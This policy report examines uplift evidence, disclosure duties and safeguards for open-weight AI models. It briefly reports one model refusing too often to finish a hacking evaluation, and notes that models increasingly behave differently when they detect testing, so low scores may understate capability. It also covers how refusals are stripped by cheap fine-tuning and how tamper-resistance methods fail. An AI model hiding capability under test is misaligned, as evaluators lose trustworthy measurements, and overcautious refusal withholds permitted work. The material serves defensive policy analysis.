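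Models now beat specialists on some tests of this kind, as Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did in virology. These scores show that a model has the knowledge, but not that a novice could use it.

Trials with people come closer to measuring uplift. In the RAND study that the NTIA relied on in 2024, 15 teams planned mock biological attacks, some with a language model from summer 2023 and some with only the internet. The difference between the two groups' plans was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). With so few teams, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

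Amazon has since run a larger planning study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Participants with a little relevant education, such as one college microbiology course for the biological scenarios, planned mock attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group used an AI model from the start, another had only a search engine, and a third planned with the search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

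The specialists sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert's. But the study confirmed a material improvement over the search engine only for radiological weapons, not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. A model can therefore give expert-level instructions without making a novice's plan measurably better than one made with a search engine.

Novices have gained more from AI models on biology problems they can solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and other organisations gave novices eight sets of such problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The tasks had definite answers, which may partly explain the contrast with Amazon's study, where participants had to put together a whole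 plan.

The best laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site. In summer 2025, 153 novices attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The main sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI models and 6.6% of those with only the internet. These percentages represent about four and five people, respectively, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

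The AI group did better on most of the tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. This means the models of mid-2025 may have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely.

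All of these trials used the internet as the baseline, not an existing open-weight model, and none appears to have tested a leading open model that someone had altered. They measure what AI adds to a search engine and provide little direct evidence of what another open release adds. The results also become outdated quickly. The Active Site trial is reassuring about mid-2025 models, but the best open models of late 2026 are considerably more capable.

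### GLM-5.2 and the effect of refusing nothing

SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 is one of the few to cover both biology and hacking in a leading open-weight model. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in both fields. Opus refused too often for SaferAI to finish the hacking test, so the hacking comparison presumably depends mainly on GPT-5.5.

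More importantly, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, so casual attackers can use it without modifying it. Two open models with the same underlying ability can therefore add different amounts of risk, at least until someone posts a copy of the more restrictive one with its refusals removed. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that the most capable models are not necessarily the ones that pose the most risk.

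GLM-5.2 will answer biological questions, but this does not show that its advice would work. SaferAI's results, as reported by The Next Web, come from test tasks rather than trials with people in a laboratory.

The public learned most of this after the release. Z.AI published the weights on June 16, 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on July 8. CAISI also measured how well GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks, but noted that people who run their own copy can bypass its safeguards. Both evaluations gave defenders useful information, but neither could affect the decision to publish the weights.

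### What attackers were using in autumn 2026

There is less evidence about what attackers are doing with AI than about what they could do, which capability tests measure. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to AI models. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

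This is official evidence that attackers are using open models, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from open models and how much from resold access to closed ones. The two call for different responses, because a closed model's developer can look for resold accounts and shut them down, but nobody can shut down a downloaded copy of an open model. If resold access accounts for most of the rise, stricter rules on publishing weights would have prevented little of it.

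The timing doesn't establish the cause of the rise either. Z.AI had planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, just before the rise began, but criminals may also have got better automated tools or easier access to closed models during the same months.

The finding also suggests a marginal risk that most tests miss, because researchers usually look for the hardest attack a model can carry out. A cheap model can increase the damage without making harder attacks possible, by letting criminals make more attempts. If good security stops 99% of attacks, 1,000 attempts a month produce 10 successes and 5,000 produce 50. A developer could help defenders anticipate this increase by reporting what each successful attack cost in its tests, as the UK AI Security Institute did for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

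### Safeguards that survive modification

An open-weight developer needs safeguards that stay in the model when someone trains it further. Researchers have tried leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data and making the finished model harder to change.

A joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and Oxford found that filtering the training data has the better record. Casper and colleagues report that removing hazardous biology took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, but the filter also removed many harmless documents.

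Sources differ on whether filtering training data reduces a model's useful abilities. Tse and colleagues report no loss on unrelated tasks, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that filtering may affect beneficial capabilities. Both can be right, because a model trained on little virology may write software as well as an unfiltered one but be less helpful to a vaccine researcher.

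Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when developers remove material on a whole field, and less well for narrow scientific topics or for general behaviors such as refusing harmful requests. It is unclear how well filtering could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer might therefore have a fairly durable safeguard for biology and none for cyberattacks, which is a reason to report on the two risks separately.

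OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that light filtering may achieve little. The company filtered harmful content from the training data and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in the same way, and found that the two performed about equally well in biology. Casper and colleagues consider the filtering ineffective. The comparison is rough because the two models may differ in other ways. Halving a dataset also leaves much of the knowledge in it.

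Even thorough filtering of training data doesn't help when a user supplies the missing information. Casper and colleagues say some methods applied after training do help, but stop working once somebody modifies the model. They know of no safeguard that works in both cases.

Attempts to make a finished model resist retraining have done worse. Researchers who invent these methods often report that their models resist thousands of training examples or more. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same kinds of model, the best resist for only several hundred training steps. Models that resist longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to run thousands of steps, so even a large improvement in laboratory tests may do little to hinder attackers in practice.

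A developer that relies on such a safeguard should therefore say who tried to defeat it, how much time and money they spent, and what the model could do afterwards. Independent attempts are better evidence than the developer's own. But no standard test exists, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour when attackers can alter it.

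### What a developer can know before release

Before publishing weights, a developer can learn much about how others might use them, but more testing will not fully remove the limits of each finding.

| What the developer can find out | What it still won't know |
|---|---|
| What the model can do with its refusals removed | What it could do with tools that people build later |
| How dangerous a skilled team can make it on a given budget | The most that any attacker could achieve |
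| How it compares with other models on the day of the test | How it will compare after the next release |
| Whether novices do better with it in a safe trial | Whether a determined group would succeed with a real weapon |
| How long its safeguards withstand known kinds of modification | Whether somebody will find a new way to remove them |

Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could keep monitoring how people used that model, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights has equally incomplete evidence and cannot monitor use after release.

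Low test scores are also becoming harder to interpret. Tse and colleagues note that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so a low score may understate what a model can do. They recommend that developers report wider uncertainty for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the model, its tools or how they release it.

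The most useful disclosure would be specific about the attacker. Zhang suggests describing the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's study covered several of these, so outsiders can argue about whether its imagined attacker was strong enough. A developer can support a claim such as "A skilled team spending $1 million did not bring this model up to our threshold in August 2025", and others can check it, which isn't true of a bare claim that the model is safe to release.

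Many developers can't afford to imitate an attacker who has a million dollars to spend. They can still test a copy of their model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, compare it with the best open model available at the time, and state that they did not try to make the copy more dangerous. Readers would then know that the result is a minimum estimate of what the model could help someone do.

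## What should be public and what only governments should be told

A developer that finds a dangerous capability has to decide whom to tell and how much. A water utility needs to know that attackers may soon be able to find flaws in its control systems, but it has little use for a transcript of a test attack. A government laboratory may need the transcript to check that the danger is real. Publishing everything would inform both the utility and the laboratory, but it would also give attackers the information they need.

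### Who can act on a warning

| Recipient | What it can do | Harm if the information leaks |
|---|---|---|
| The public, including researchers and customers | Check the developer's claims, compare models and decide whether to use one | Attackers can read a public report from the first day, so it has to be safe for them to see |
| A government | Order more tests, warn agencies and allies, and press companies to act | High, because it may hold the fullest account of the capability |
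| Outside evaluators | Repeat the tests and challenge the conclusions | High, because they may hold test questions, ways round the safeguards and access to the model |
| Threatened sectors, such as utilities, hospitals and DNA suppliers | Repair systems, screen orders and watch for attacks | Lower, if the warning covers only what to protect and by when |
| Rival developers | Test their own models for the same capability and add safeguards | They learn that the capability is achievable, and perhaps how to build it |

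A government is the most useful single recipient of a report, because it can pass different parts to different people. But it may also want the capability for itself. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 proposal for an American early-warning system, suggests that the United States give other countries credible signals that it won't turn a reported capability into a weapon.

A whole sector is harder to warn in confidence than a few agencies because it has so many members. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a warning. Telling five agencies gives about a 5% chance of at least one leak, while telling 200 utilities gives about 87%. Anyone warning a whole sector should therefore assume that attackers will read the message. A message such as "Expect automated attacks on this type of controller by spring, and install these updates first" would help utilities a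 great deal while giving attackers very little.

### How disclosure works for software flaws

Security researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the software that runs a utility's pumps. Posting it online would let attackers use it before the utility could respond, but keeping quiet would leave the utility exposed to anyone else who finds it. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher tells the software's maker in private, the maker releases a fix, and one of them then publishes the flaw. Researchers often set a publication deadline, commonly 90 days, so the maker can't suppress the report.

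Publishing the flaw at the end lets customers see why they should install the fix and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake. The procedure works because the maker can usually remove the flaw. The same steps give different results when the discovery is an AI model's capability.

| Step | Flaw in software | Capability of a closed model | Capability of a model people have downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
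| Private report | The finder tells the maker | The finder tells the developer and a government | The finder tells the developer, a government and those who protect the likely targets |
| Repair | The maker issues a fix | The developer delays release, filters answers or limits access | The developer can offer a safer version, but existing copies don't change |
| Protection | Customers install the fix | The limits hold while defenders prepare | Defenders have to protect the targets without any limits on the model |
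| Publication | Once customers can get the fix | Once defenders have had time to act, and before other models catch up | As soon as defenders can use the warning, because attackers may already have noticed |

Even for a closed model, the developer's fix is temporary, because restricting its own model doesn't stop other companies from reaching the same ability. Open models have recently matched closed models' hacking abilities within about four to seven months.

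Nobody can repair every copy of a model that has been downloaded, so the warning has to go to the people who protect the targets. In cybersecurity, these defenders can respond well by running the same model on their own software. Each flaw it finds is an ordinary one that the software's maker can fix.

No company can update the human immune system the way it can patch software. A warning that a downloaded model can help someone make a pathogen would have to go to companies that make DNA to order, which can screen for suspicious requests, and to the laboratories that detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. Some of these measures take years, so the warning is unlikely to stay secret until they are all in place.

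### The 2024 proposal and what exists now

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* draws on interviews with 66 experts to adapt the procedure for reporting software vulnerabilities so that it covers AI. Whoever finds a dangerous capability would tell both the model's developer and a coordinator, preferably in government. The coordinator would pass important reports to a working group led by the agency responsible for that kind of threat, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for attacks on infrastructure. The Department of Health and Human Services could have a central role in handling reports about biological weapons.

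The working group would check the finding and then choose a response. Officials could order tests of models trained at a similar scale to learn whether the capability was already widespread. They could ask DNA suppliers to improve their screening. The developer could pause the model or restrict who uses it, and cloud companies could refuse to host it.

According to the proposal, disclosure can prevent serious harm only if, while defenders prepare, attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Publishing the weights makes the model available to attackers immediately, so defenders have only until attackers notice what it can do, which may not be long for a model that millions of people download.

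In the proposal's second worked example, improvements to an open-source tool for biological design give it a meaningful ability to help design pathogens. Governments use the reports to follow the tool's progress and gradually develop countermeasures. This is slower and less certain than the response in the cyber example, where the developer still controls the model, but it is probably the best a warning system can do for an open tool.

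Experts told the project that current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A company might report everything for fear of being punished for staying silent, which could overwhelm the coordinator, or report nothing for fear that its legal protections won't cover the report. The proposal recommends that government and industry first agree on common terms and a way to rank reports.

Little of the system exists. The proposal would have strengthened the reporting rules in President Biden's executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. California receives confidential risk summaries from a few large developers, and members of the Frontier Model Forum warn one another, but neither arrangement connects outside researchers with everyone who needs to respond.

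The closest federal body is Gold Eagle, the White House clearinghouse, but it handles software flaws rather than reports about the models themselves. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a nonprofit's lawsuit for government records, the White House has not named the participating companies or the terms they accepted. Gold Eagle appears to depend on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Those protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and then continued on short extensions. A senior official said at the launch that without renewal, the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

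Gold Eagle could help reduce the risk from a downloaded model's hacking abilities by passing the flaws the model finds to the people who fix them. Its announced purpose does not cover reports that a model can help someone make a pathogen.

### What outsiders can do with published results

Public reports let outsiders find mistakes that the developer missed. OpenAI reported that its closed model o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) explain in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in the harder format it recommends, where a model has to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format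 may have hidden progress on a dangerous skill, and outsiders could work that out because OpenAI had stated which format it used.

Published scores also let readers make comparisons that a developer leaves out. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts from other studies. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six chemical and biological tests and may have equalled them on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

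Companies that adopt a model may take on some of its legal and operational risks, so they have their own reasons to read these documents. But a public document is useful only if it is specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many policies described important steps with phrases such as "may consider", so readers could not tell whether a company had kept its word.

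Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation. Outsiders could notice this because earlier versions of the policies were public. If companies had sent them only to a government, the public would have had to rely on officials to notice and object.

### What attackers and rivals could learn

A report can help attackers by giving them instructions or by drawing their attention to something they hadn't thought of trying. The instructions are usually easier to remove. For example, a developer can publish that its model beat virologists at troubleshooting without printing the questions, the model's best answers or the prompts that produced them. Drawing attention is harder to avoid because a warning about a new kind of attack has to describe the attack to some extent.

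Rivals can learn from a result even if the method is kept secret. If a company reported that its unreleased model could break into a well-defended network, other developers and foreign intelligence agencies would know that the ability was achievable and worth paying for. This is a good reason to tell a government first and the public later. The reason is weaker once the model is on sale, because rivals can then test it themselves, although its safeguards may hide some of its abilities.

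Once an open-weight model is released, keeping its test results secret protects very little, since anyone can run the tests. The developer may still have reason to withhold its methods for making the model more dangerous, as OpenAI withheld the altered copies of gpt-oss. But withholding the scores would mainly keep them from defenders who lack the staff to run the tests.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. SB 53 also allows redactions for security reasons, but it doesn't require an independent expert to confirm publicly that what remains is a fair account.

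The compromise works only if the independent body is free to disagree in public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Trump administration officials told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the president's June order. CAISI did publish its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that summer. Even so, a centre that needs permission to publish would provide only weak assurance that American companies' claims are true.

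### What a report should contain under STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, short for a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, with advice from 23 experts in government, industry, universities and civil society. Its first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

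- **The threat:** which danger the test relates to, what score would suggest or rule out that danger, and a sample question with an answer
- **The test:** how many questions it has, what form they take, and who or what graded the answers
- **The model:** the exact version, which safeguards were on, and how the testers tried to get its best performance
- **The scores:** typical results, the uncertainty around them, and what happened under other conditions
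- **The baseline:** how people did on the same test, or another suitable comparison
- **The conclusion:** what the developer inferred, what evidence would prove it wrong, how it expects future models to do, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so a full report of a weak test could still score highly. McCaslin and colleagues consider test reports especially important for open-weight models, because developers often can't reverse those releases.

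Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three closed-model reports from spring 2025, on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. At least one report gave some or all of the required information for 16 of the 23 criteria, but only eight criteria were fully met in any report. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory procedures and eight of 22 for a test on biological threats. The Gemini report's best result was five of 19.

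None of the three gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or clear conditions that would have disproved the developer's conclusion. For example, Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether these tested recall or planning. One question with its dangerous details blacked out would have made that clear.

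Reed and colleagues did not score any report on an open-weight model, but OpenAI published detailed tests of gpt-oss in August 2025. The table compares that work, including the study by Wallace and colleagues, with OpenAI's o3 report. Both are more than a year old, so they illustrate how the two kinds of report differ rather than what companies publish now.

| Item | o3, a closed model | gpt-oss, an open-weight model |
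|---|---|---|
| How the test was made | Clearly explained a change from multiple-choice to written answers in one test, but not the effect of the easier virology format | Explained how scientists wrote up 52 unpublished laboratory procedures for a new test |
| What attackers could change | Outsiders had no weights to retrain | Tested a copy without refusals and copies with extra biology training |
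| Human baseline | Gave experts' scores on the virology test | Gave experts' scores on several tests, with 12 experts answering questions on the new procedures |
| Comparison with other models | Included OpenAI's earlier o1 | Included o3 and three open-weight models from other companies |
| Conclusion on biology | Below OpenAI's "High" threshold | Below "High" even after retraining, though the release might add a small amount of capability |

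The gpt-oss work is more useful for deciding whether to publish weights, because it covers altered copies and the models that attackers could already download. STREAM's checklist has no separate item for either, and a developer can satisfy its item on safeguards just by stating that the safeguards were on. A version of the checklist for open-weight models should add an item on altered copies and another on models that attackers can already download.

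In Amazon's 2026 study of attack planning, Gupta and colleagues recommend setting the standard for a material improvement before the test begins. They published their own standard, along with who could take part and how specialists scored the plans. Readers can therefore see what result would have counted against the company, and developers can disclose all of this without publishing an attack plan.

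### The secret American review

The Trump administration's review of unreleased models is a useful test of the case for secrecy, because officials have kept the rules confidential as well as the results. Trump's June order called for classified tests and thresholds, but it did not classify the framework for how the review works.

The White House finished its AI framework in August but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Protect Democracy quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

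The companies at the August 4 briefing included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies taking part would get the framework's details. According to a source in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), only a handful of those invited were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that by September only a few people had seen it, and that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the talks.

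Some of the contents have leaked. Mitchell reports that reviewers would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it, and that employees' access would be limited during the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to the final product, but by then the developer may have known about a dangerous capability for months.

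#### Whether secrecy favours large companies

On September 9, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

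Government review could give a model an advantage with customers. A bank choosing between two models might prefer the reviewed one, even if it didn't know what the review involved. Nolan reports that smaller developers fear this effect, and that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. Early access could also give companies an advantage, because a security firm that got a powerful model before its competitors could offer customers better protection.

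The direct burden on small companies is probably light, because the framework leaves out open models and Mitchell's sources expected it to exclude many developers of less advanced systems. Companies just behind the leaders have the strongest complaint, since they may soon build a model that qualifies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that such a company would have to decide whether to opt in without having seen the terms. The loss of customers is still only a prediction.

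Secrecy also affects safety research. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published long accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion within about six weeks of it becoming public. Evaluators could then start work on preventing a repeat, but Protect Democracy argues that they had no way to know whether the federal review tested for the same failure. American allies are in a similar position. According to Conner, it was still unclear in October whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

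#### The reasons for confidentiality

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests. A foreign developer that knew the thresholds would learn which abilities worry American agencies, and a domestic one could train its model to score just below the thresholds. The names of the trusted partners are also sensitive, because thieves would learn from them which organisations had access to powerful hacking models before release. The government adds that it drew up the list of partners from customer information that companies had given it in confidence.

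The reasons for secrecy apply much less to the procedure. Attackers would gain little from knowing which agencies take part, how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge a decision. The European Union publishes the rules for its most capable models, while companies send their full model reports to regulators. California also has a public law and confidential risk summaries. In both places, small developers can read what they would have to do, and officials can still protect what they learn about a particular model.

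Many critics accept this division. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories concede that some parts of the framework may need to stay confidential, and Protect Democracy says it isn't seeking the classified tests or thresholds. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects more broadly that the government is hiding the criteria, the companies involved and the trusted partners. Publishing the criteria in general terms would address part of that objection without revealing the test questions.

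#### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

Protect Democracy asked for the documents on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records, and sued on September 1. The government released 132 pages that month, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) said they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. The government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

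Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an October 30 letter in which the government said it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding every page. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The last is a draft executive order, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle. None of the records is described as Gold Eagle's terms of participation.

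The letter says that releasing the information "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The government is withholding the framework partly under an exemption for properly classified information, although the White House acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or they may consider only some passages classified, in which case they would have to explain why they can't release the rest. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by November 6.

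## Whether the duties can reach foreign developers, modifiers and hosts

Most duties to disclose dangerous capabilities fall on the company that trained the model. With an open-weight model, that company may be abroad, and others soon have copies. One of them may retrain the model, a website may store it for anyone to download, and a cloud company may run it for paying customers. Five hypothetical cases show how far the present rules and the main federal bill apply to each of these parties.

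### Five cases under four sets of rules

- A: A large American company offers a closed model in the United States and Europe. It trained the model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, earned $10 billion last year and spent $15 billion on AI.
- B: An American start-up with $40 million in revenue publishes the weights of a model it trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.
- C: A Chinese company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and publishes the weights under a free licence, including to users in Europe.
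- D: One person retrains the Chinese model with 10²⁰ operations so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, then posts the new copy.
- E: A website hosts the weights of all three open models.

| Who must disclose | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | EU AI Act | US voluntary review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large closed developer | Safety framework, risk results, incidents and confidential summaries of internal risks | The same, plus yearly audits and a licensed verifier's reports | Test results, risk assessment and serious incidents | Up to 30 days' early access, if the company agrees |
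| B: start-up | Basic facts about the model, and incidents, with no fines | Basic facts and incidents, with fines | The same as A, if the model is available in Europe | Nothing |
| C: Chinese developer | Nothing | Nothing | Copyright policy and summary of training content | Nothing |
| D: retrainer | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| E: host | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

American and European rules differ most in how they treat the start-up. Under the FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer would have to report the risk assessments it made under its safety framework. But in the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, only large developers have to write a framework, so the start-up could leave that part of its report empty. The bill's revenue threshold applies to total revenue over three years, so the start-up would pass it by earning $40 million two years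 in a row, but it would also have to meet the spending threshold to count as large.

In Europe, the start-up's model is 20 times over the threshold for systemic risk, so the company's small size and the model's open-source release don't exempt it. EU officials could therefore get a risk assessment of an American model, even though no American agency could demand one under these rules.

The Chinese model is at 80% of the European threshold. Unless the Commission designates it individually, the company must produce only a copyright policy and a summary of training content, and neither would reveal whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The AI Act normally requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, but it exempts those whose models are open-source and don't pose systemic risk, so officials might have no contact in Europe. The FRONTIER Act would cover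 a Chinese model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, because the bill applies to developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". But it would be hard to collect a fine from a company with no American offices or bank accounts.

In the last three cases, nobody automatically has to tell a Western government or the public what the model could help an attacker do.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

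The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, the AI Act's term for the party that owes the duties. The usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the Chinese model, the threshold is:

8 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴

The retrainer used about 1/27,000 of that, and so has no duties. A modifier who passed the test would have to document only the change, unless the original model presented a systemic risk. In that case the modifier would take on the full duties for such models.

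The amount of computation used to modify a model is a reasonable measure of the work involved but a poor measure of the added danger, since training on a few dozen examples can be enough to remove refusals. Lowering the computation threshold far enough to cover such small changes would also cover nearly everyone who adapts an open model, including a hospital team that wants better summaries of patient notes. A narrower rule could require anyone who publishes a copy without refusals to label it and name the original. People who post such copies often advertise that the refusals are gone, so the label would give attackers little new information, and it would help hosts and investigators find the copies. The rule wouldn't reach anyone who keeps a copy private.

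The American texts are less clear about modifiers. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On the more natural reading, a person who briefly fine-tunes the start-up's model has not trained a frontier model. On a stricter reading, the start-up's 2 × 10²⁶ operations count towards that person's total, so everyone who adapts the model becomes a frontier developer. Legislators probably didn't intend that result, and they could rule it out by adding a sentence.

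### Model hosts and cloud companies

The Commission's guidelines treat a company that uploads a model, not the site that stores it, as the provider. That seems right for capability tests, which a site with hundreds of thousands of models couldn't run. But *Responsibility follows control*, a dri.es blog post on open-weight models, points out that a repository does control what it displays about a model's origin, which security checks it runs on uploaded files and which access restrictions it sets.

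A modest duty could require a host to ask each uploader which model the new one came from, whether anyone removed its refusals, and where to find its test results, and then to show the answers on the download page. If nobody had tested the model, the host would have to say so there. A hospital choosing between two models would learn something about them with little effort. Some uploaders would lie, and the host couldn't check most answers, though it could act on complaints.

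Hosts could also delay listing a very large new model for a week or two while a government laboratory tested it. This would work mainly for developers who were willing to wait, since others could publish on another site or in another country, or let users share the files among themselves.

Cloud companies have a stronger position, at least for the biggest models, because most small groups have to rent the hardware to run them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act. A company that runs the model and sells its answers can see and filter requests and report an attack to the authorities. A company that only rents out machines knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but normally not what they ask the model. Forcing it to monitor requests would remove the privacy that leads hospitals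 and banks to choose open models.

The incident duties in SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice could be extended fairly easily to companies that run models for customers, because they already keep the necessary records. For companies that only rent out machines, an identity check on very large customers is probably as far as a law could usefully go. Neither measure would reach smaller models, because people can run them at home.

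Recent Chinese licences may give American law another way to reach foreign developers, through the companies that host their models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Alibaba and Moonshot have begun to seek a share of revenue from outside companies that run their models. An American cloud company that wants to sell Moonshot's model may therefore need a contract with Moonshot. American law can't easily order a company in Beijing to publish test results, but it could forbid a cloud company in Virginia to sign such a contract unless the developer has published them. A developer that didn't publish would then lose revenue. This rule wouldn't affect models whose licences let anyone host them for free.

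### Business users, public buyers and the House report

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

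The chairmen compare these models to the Chinese telecoms equipment that small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to create a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to find than equipment, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from.

Of the report's 12 recommendations, Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several that bear on disclosure. They include:

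- an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product
- a standard for where models come from
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models
- a bar on using those models for federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

The federal government had already started on the last of these. In October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their IT systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

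The bill of materials is the most useful idea here for disclosure. Suppose a hospital buys scheduling software from a company that built it on an adapted copy of an open model. A government laboratory then reports that the original model is easy to trick into leaking data. Without a bill of materials, the hospital has no reason to think the finding concerns its software. Business users seem to need this. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) finds that many organisations adopt open models for cost, privacy and control without dealing with the risks.

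The ban is harder to assess because the chairmen want it for more than one reason. They worry that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't catch, and that American companies will come to depend on suppliers who later raise prices or cut off access. Keeping the models out of power stations would help with both problems but would do much less about attackers.

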